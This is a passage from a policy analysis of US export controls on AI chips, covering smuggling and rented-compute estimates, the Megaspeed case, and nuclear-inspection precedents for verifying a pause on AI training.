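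Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules name China, but both governments acted after months of American pressure, and China was the obvious target. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools, it in turn exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The threat of American jurisdiction gives supplier countries a reason to write their own rules, and a treaty could use the same threat to bring in countries that are slow to sign.

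In January 2025 BIS placed duties on the companies that fabricate and package chips, since a designer can lie to them about what a chip is for or who will receive it. A foundry must now presume that any processor it makes on an advanced production line is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). Designers have needed more time to register than BIS expected, and BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved their deadline from April to the end of December 2026.

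These duties have since become stricter. Since November 2026, a foundry has needed a licence to send a restricted chip to any country if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the chip's designer. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide to the change by the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that designers with headquarters in Israel cannot count as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have BIS's approval. For a pause, this part of the rules is more useful than the limits on finished chips because it already requires foundries and packaging companies to establish who designed each advanced processor and how large it is. Inspectors would need the same records to count new AI chips where they are made.

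### National quotas that never took effect

By 2024 the rules covered China and about forty other countries, along with Chinese companies' branches elsewhere. The Biden administration tried to extend them worldwide in its last week, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could have bought chips freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could have bought almost none. Every other country would have had a quota for 2025 to 2027 of about 790 million TPP, the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, with ways for trusted companies to obtain more.

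The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless developers had published them.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law-firm guide, attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and America's partners. BIS formally withdrew the quotas and the control on weights in November 2026.

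The AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other American rule to the worldwide inventory that a pause would need, because it allotted computing power to countries in a unit that officials could count. But it set no limit for the United States or its closest allies, and the countries it did limit had no say in their allotments. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of whether countries would accept quotas that also applied to the United States.

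### Selling the H200 to China

The Trump administration then relaxed the limit for China itself. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and has more and faster memory than the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

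BIS evidently drew these limits around particular products. The H200 scores 15,824 and has 4,800 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, scores about 20,900 and has 6,000. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, well over the limit. BIS justified the change by citing the benefits of American leadership in AI. Each time officials raised the supercomputer limit, they had argued that buyers could already get similar machines elsewhere, but BIS did not make that argument here.

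An applicant has to meet several conditions. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and exports must not delay any American customer's order or take foundry capacity from American users. Since the product's launch, the total TPP that the applicant has shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. This makes it pointless to design another chip only for China, like the H20, because its quota would be zero. But because the cap is a ratio, it keeps the United States ahead of China while letting both countries' totals grow without limit. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send China 500,000, ten times the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-group country for three years.

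The rule covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China. Before they leave the United States, an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the speed, memory and link figures in the application. A treaty could use the same method to check a manufacturer's declarations, though the tests don't show who will use the chips.

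BIS relies on the customer for that. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence users or for weapons programmes, describe the buyer's physical security, and submit the buyer's procedures for screening anyone who will rent the chips remotely. It must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries. A cloud company that receives the chips may not give model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. India made the same kind of promise for its supercomputer in 1987, but it also accepted supervision of the machine, which Chinese buyers of the H200 do not. BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. It expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

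### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Export law has always suited machines better than services. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia over the internet. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

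On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule to close the gap, which took effect three days later. An interim rule applies while the agency collects comments, here until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. Unusually, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that BIS's own department was not the rule's main supporter.

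The rule still regulates the hardware, but it makes the licence depend on who will use it. An exporter needs a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores, so in H100s the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

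This number is low. The reporting threshold for American cluster owners under Executive Order 14110 was more than a hundred times higher. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that even the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export over twice as much without a licence, by treating it as a small order.

The companies in question are those with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. WilmerHale describes the count as covering the access that all such companies receive. If so, a Malaysian data centre that rents 600 H100s to a firm in Beijing and 200 to the Singapore subsidiary of a firm in Shanghai is over the threshold. Splitting the chips between buildings does not help, because the count includes "linked data centers", separate sites whose networks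 let them share work. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that the rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company.

BIS expects the exporter to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. Law firms disagree about what happens if the data centre refuses to disclose this. WilmerHale and Holland & Knight read the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a violation, while *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* describes the refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

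The November rule has one exemption, for data centres whose restricted customers use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The system may not generate anything new, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. This is the only part of the rule that depends on what the chips compute, and it doesn't distinguish between training a model and running one, as a pause on training would need to. Even for the simpler distinction it makes, the rule provides no means of checking beyond the exporter's report and the data centre's own records.

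### Chips that have already shipped

The most novel part of the rule concerns chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within that country, and the owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were doing so before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

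BIS may not have the legal power to do this. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend its authority to cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale observes that BIS has now acted without it, and that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition a 90-day licence would lift. BIS also claims that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, because shipping chips "for an entity" in China always included shipping them to a data centre where that entity was the main remote user. It invites companies that disagreed to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

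Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not said how it will judge applications, or what happens to a data centre that applies in time and gets no answer. A court may well narrow the rule, but it is still the closest American precedent for regulating what owners do with AI chips they have already bought. The penalty is losing future supplies, which should matter to a data-centre company that must keep buying new chips to stay in business.

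### Five more countries

The same rule requires a licence to send restricted chips to any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be passed on to China. That brings the number of countries where exports need a licence to about 45. When BIS reviews applications, it will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Most shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and companies it has already vetted need none.

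In the five added countries, the licence requirement does not apply to companies with American headquarters or an American parent. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report of every shipment, including the product, its TPP, the quantity, the destination and the end users. The reports will give BIS a running record of where American companies put their chips in these countries, but will not show whether the chips stay there. Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, which would require the chips to have built-in location verification.

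### American laboratories and Chinese clusters

None of these rules limits training in the United States. A sale from Nvidia to an American laboratory is not an export, so the laboratory can build a cluster of any size and train any model on it without BIS approval. Since the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, no export control depends on the amount of computation used in training. The November rule's licence requirement applies to chips sent or transferred abroad, so it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre in Virginia.

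American officials have no right to inspect data centres in China. They can ask to check on an exported item, but the Chinese government decides whether the visit takes place, as it did for American computers in the 1990s. The 2022 rules strengthened BIS's response by letting it tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent such checks, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* explains. A company restricted in this way loses access to American goods until officials can visit.

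That is a strong incentive for a company that hopes to buy more American chips, but no incentive for one that has switched to Huawei's. It would also weaken under a pause. If the parties stopped selling AI chips altogether, the US government could no longer threaten to withhold the next shipment and would need another way to get access for its inspectors.

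## Have the export controls on AI chips worked?

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the controls aim to give the United States the largest possible lead by denying China the chips to develop and run AI models at scale. Some chips can still reach China without defeating this aim, as long as the controls keep China's total far below America's, which they have done so far. It is much harder to tell how much they have held back China's AI models.

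### China's share of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It gives these estimates in H100-equivalents, with ranges meant to be 90% likely to contain the true figure:

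| Source of chips | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly pick a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and record the resulting totals. The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so China could use roughly 14% of that total. Without the rented chips, its share was about 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure. A second ChinaTalk analyst made a separate estimate from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models, and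 also arrived at about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence in its estimate only to within a factor of ten.

The total understates China's capacity for inference, because the about 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought add only 224,000 to it. Training also depends on the size of individual clusters, where China seems further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

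### What limits Chinese chipmaking

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. In December 2025 McGuire had used that same number as a deliberately extreme assumption, to show that Huawei would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. The official estimate was therefore far too low, but the conclusion officials drew from it still holds.

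Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, while Nvidia's current chips are several times faster than an H100. Huawei's output would therefore equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, which suits them to the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt. The rest will depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

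Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, is another limit. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. If a factory averaged one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, about 51% of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres would be free of defects, compared with 67% of pieces measuring 400. Huawei reduced the size of its processor pieces from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

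The yield problem comes partly from a lack of tools. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it relies on repeated exposures with older ones. This is slow and expensive. It also fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

Huawei's software is also immature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

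Chinese memory production is growing fast. On optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so the United States would keep its lead. But it would equal most of the computing power the world had bought by the end of 2025, so anyone enforcing a pause on training would have to account for Huawei's chips even if Nvidia made far more.

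### Stockpiles and front companies

Chinese companies bought heavily while each gap in the rules lasted. By ChinaTalk's count, they legally acquired about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s between the October 2022 and October 2023 rules. They also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and would run out in 2026. The memory control therefore took more than a year to limit chip production, and Huawei's output in 2025 is weak evidence of what it can sustain.

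Huawei also got processors from TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying it since 2020. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million pieces of processor silicon, called dies, for Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024. The orders reportedly came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any dealings with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, when it issued the rules that make foundries check who their customers are.

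Three million dies could account for nearly all the AI chips Huawei had delivered. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which use two, so Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies. McGuire suspects that TSMC made most or even all of those dies. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC processors and South Korean memory. If TSMC made them all, smuggled chips and illicit dies together supplied about 60% of the AI computing power inside China, and the table's figure for Chinese designs reflects weak enforcement more than the output of Chinese factories.

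### Smuggling

The best-known early estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The paper drew on reports in six news outlets, including one about a smuggler who handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million.

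Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 and reaches 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it added up every public allegation of missing or diverted chips (about 282,000 H100-equivalents), adjusted for false and exaggerated claims, and then scaled up to include undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips in China by the amount each might sell. These dealers are fairly easy to find because selling the chips is legal there.

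The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that public cases cover about a quarter of it, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged smuggling, one concerning Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and the other concerning employees of Supermicro, an American server manufacturer.

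The Justice Department has charged several Supermicro employees, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of the servers arrived there in April and May 2025. According to a letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee, the shipments included Nvidia's B200, which no Chinese customer can legally buy. When ChinaTalk added the case to its simulation, the median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro allegations are still unproven, but a plea agreement in a smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, gives firmer evidence that 1,776 H100s reached China.

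Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records can differ for reasons other than smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

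Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Quartz reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, contradicted him. The order for 2,400 H100s was diverted even though it was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's own staff. As with the supercomputers of the 1990s, the inspection only showed where the machines were on one day.

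### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in another country without breaking American law. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so estimates vary more than those for smuggling. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower number is the total from the deals that journalists and companies have disclosed. The upper number is all the chips available to rent worldwide minus those that American AI laboratories use. King thinks the true figure is near the lower number.

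Rented chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The Institute published its forecast before the November rule had any effect. ChinaTalk's central estimate is already above a third.

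Distance does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using chips rented abroad for large training runs. Training needs fast connections between the chips in a cluster, but a developer in Beijing can start a run in Malaysia and collect the weights when it finishes. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible, citing the delay in sending data over such distances, but laws against moving Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

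Rented chips do have one advantage for an enforcer, because their owner can cut off a customer the same day, which the US government cannot do with chips smuggled into China.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed runs data centres in Southeast Asia and rents computing power to Chinese companies. In a 2025 letter, Senator Tom Cotton called it a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company that he said the Chinese government owns. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion by November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia had found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the missing chips may not have gone to China. Epoch AI's range for how many went there starts at zero.

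The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. This account comes from a joint statement by the two departments, summarised in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The New York Times made the investigation public in October 2025, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025).

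Even then, the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had supported a listing "for months", but that Commerce "has the pen". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's sales, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). President Trump suggested instead that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

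The president's explanation fits a wider pattern. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in July 2026 that Commerce had added no companies to the list since 9 October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), a reposted news article. It suggests that the department had stopped using its main blacklist during a trade truce and that Megaspeed was one of the companies that benefited.

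The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, a week after issuing the rule on rented computing, CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months earlier. Singapore and Malaysia have both confirmed investigations, and Singapore's concerns possible false declarations about where servers were going.

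BIS is a small agency for this work. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2024, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, and it has fewer than 600 staff to police a country that exports about $2 trillion of goods a year. More staff might have found the missing chips, or established that they were never missing. But by mid-2025 BIS had identified Megaspeed as a problem and sent agents to its premises. After that, it lacked a decision from the top of the department, which a larger budget would not have provided.

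### Did the controls buy time or build a competitor?

Defenders of the controls point to what Chinese developers say and do. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper of December 2025. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* notes that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscribers after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because its servers were near capacity. McGuire says Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, so a Chinese share of only 10% of the world's AI computing power, with China's own chips included, suggests that the controls have held China back considerably.

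Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the opposite view. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure, saying they had made Chinese companies buy from domestic designers and pushed Beijing to invest aggressively in its own supply chain. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*, a Slovak news report. Nvidia also expected a $5.5 billion charge after the US government restricted exports of its H20 chip. Huawei has gained from the restrictions and expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

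Huang is clearly right about the lost sales, but Beijing shares the blame because it restricted imports of the H20 when Washington allowed the chip again in July 2025. His claim about what caused China's chip industry is weaker, since Beijing set up a national investment fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first general rule on AI chips. The controls did give Huawei customers, because Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. Those customers find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model in 2027, mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips.

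The United States restricted both chips and chipmaking tools. The tool controls hold Huawei back, while the chip controls bring it customers. Forecasters disagree about which effect will be stronger. The consultancy Futurum predicts in *Escape Velocity* that China's AI chips will be free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI expects them to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Epoch AI's case is more persuasive because it follows the supply of memory and tools. Futurum relies partly on Huawei's rapid revenue growth, but much of that revenue depended on TSMC dies and stockpiled memory that Huawei can't easily replace.

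China is much closer to America in AI models than in chips. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines several benchmarks into one index. In September 2026 it listed Claude Opus 5.5, the leading American model, at 58. That month Xiaomi, a Chinese developer, claimed 46.3 for its own model and cited scores of 45 and 44 for two Chinese rivals, as SiliconANGLE reported in "Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family". The gap is modest for laboratories whose country has a tenth of the world's AI chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that Chinese laboratories have narrowed the gap despite their shortage of computing power, and attributes this to their habit of publishing models for others to build on.

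Defenders of the controls can use these scores to argue that the gap would have closed without the controls, and critics can use them to argue that a shortage of chips has made little difference. The scores can't settle the matter, partly because it is unclear how short of chips the best Chinese laboratories were. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. If he is right, these companies got around the controls, and nobody has seen how well they would have done if the controls had held.

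Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing what would have happened if China could buy chips freely. It would have had more and better chips, but its companies might have worked less on efficiency. Chan told a congressional committee that this work is partly a response to scarce computing power. Nobody knows how much Beijing would have spent on chipmaking without the controls. The controls have very probably reduced the amount of computing power in China, but any estimate of how many months they have set back its progress in AI is a guess.

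### Slowing a rival compared with stopping every large run

Epoch AI's central estimate is that AI chips smuggled into China make up about 3% of the world's stock. A government trying to stay ahead in AI can tolerate that much smuggling, because the other 97% matters more to who leads. It would be too much under a pause on training, which depends on preventing anyone from assembling even one large cluster that inspectors miss.

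Suppose a violator gathered 20,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the chips in that estimate. At 30% of peak speed, the time to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, would be:

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 195 days.

A leak of 3% of 3% would therefore be enough for a training run that a pause might well prohibit. Smugglers' customers would still have to bring the chips together and connect them, which is harder than buying them. Many of the orders reporters found were for only 200 or 300 chips.

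If the Chinese government signed a treaty to pause AI training, it would also have a reason to shut down the chip smuggling dealers it now tolerates, which would make private violations much harder. This would not help if the government itself were the violator. American sales records could not reveal what it was hiding, because they list smuggled chips as sales to someone else.

A pause on training would need faster enforcement than an export control, which still denies the buyer future chips even if it takes effect late. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's inventory amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, and if they are all in one place, they could finish the same run in 35 days. The Commerce Department took about two years from opening its investigation to blacklisting the company.

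## What do nuclear and chemical inspections teach about limiting equipment with civilian uses?

A uranium centrifuge can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and some chemicals used to make plastics are also poison gases. For decades, governments have let foreign inspectors into plants that handle such equipment and chemicals. Export controls never gave American officials that kind of access to Chinese data centres, and a pause on AI training would depend on such access.

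### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept the agency's checks, called safeguards. Baker (2023) explains how these work in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Each state declares its nuclear material and where it is. Plant operators record what arrives, leaves and remains. Inspectors check these records by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

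Even a false declaration can be useful, because a lie is easier to detect when it includes details that inspectors can check. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The agency estimates how long the state would need to turn that amount into metal bomb parts, assuming it has already built and tested everything else. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time allowed for detecting a theft should roughly match this estimate.

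| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual inspection interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

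A state that stole plutonium metal could therefore finish its bomb parts before the next monthly visit, which is one reason the agency also inspects at random times. Critics cited by Baker think a state could make a bomb with one-eighth to one-half of the official quantities.

Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. To decide how many containers to check, the IAEA uses the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

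where N is the number of containers, β is the chance of missing a theft that the agency will accept, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty eight, so for a 90% chance of detection inspectors must check 251. If the thief instead took a tenth of the plutonium from each of 80 cans, checking 29 would be enough, but only with instruments sensitive enough to notice the missing tenth.

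Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Some seals contain an electronic circuit that records each time they are opened and can report it remotely. If the seals are intact and the recordings complete, inspectors can assume their last count still holds. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If that continuity is lost, inspectors have to count again.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

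After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon while under IAEA safeguards. Iraq had done the secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The work did not show up in Iraq's declared accounts, and the IAEA had little power under its agreements to look elsewhere. Baker reports that the negotiators of those agreements had expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, doubted that most states could build them, and thought governments would reject inspectors with wider access.

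By Baker's count, Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under IAEA safeguards agreements, and safeguards failed to reveal them in time. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) therefore overstates the record when it calls safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq as the exception. But Baker found no case of a state trying to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility that the IAEA was monitoring. The more closely inspectors watch declared training clusters, the more likely a violator is to build an undeclared one.

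In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. States that sign it must declare more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit the declared places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and test it for uranium particles. In Iran they found such particles at three undeclared sites.

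The protocol is voluntary. In 2021 it was in force alongside full safeguards in 132 states, but the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of them had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The agency depends heavily on national intelligence services for tips about where to look.

### The Iran agreement as a partial shutdown

Iran reached the Iran deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany in July 2015. It is the closest precedent for an obligation to shut down equipment, because Iran took working machines out of service and let inspectors check that they stayed out.

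Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and kept 6,104. Of those, 5,060 continued enriching uranium at Natanz, but Iran could not use the 1,044 at Fordow for enrichment. Iran moved the remaining 13,000 or so into storage at Natanz, where the IAEA monitored them with seals and cameras. It could take them out only to replace broken machines. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had done this, and the other parties lifted sanctions.

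The negotiators based the number of machines on breakout time, which here meant how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to break the agreement. The US government put it at two to three months before the deal and wanted at least a year. A rough calculation shows how the number of centrifuges achieves this. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making a bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units, and one of Iran's basic centrifuges does about 0.9 a year, so the machines at Natanz would need:

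5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years.

All 19,000 centrifuges would need about three and a half months, or less if Iran started with partly enriched uranium. Most of the effort goes into the first few percent of enrichment, so the deal also capped Iran's stockpile at 300 kg and its enrichment at 3.67%.

The same method works for AI chips. If the forbidden goal is a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and chips reach 30% of their peak speed, the number of H100s that would need a full year is:

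10²⁶ ÷ (31.5 million seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 10,700.

Model weights saved halfway through a training run are like partly enriched uranium, since the developer has only the second half left to do. Idle chips are a bigger problem than stored centrifuges. Iran would have had to reinstall its centrifuges and reconnect their pipes, while a cluster left in place needs little more than power. A state that restarted 100,000 idle H100s could finish the run in 39 days. Removing chips from their racks would therefore delay a restart longer than switching them off.

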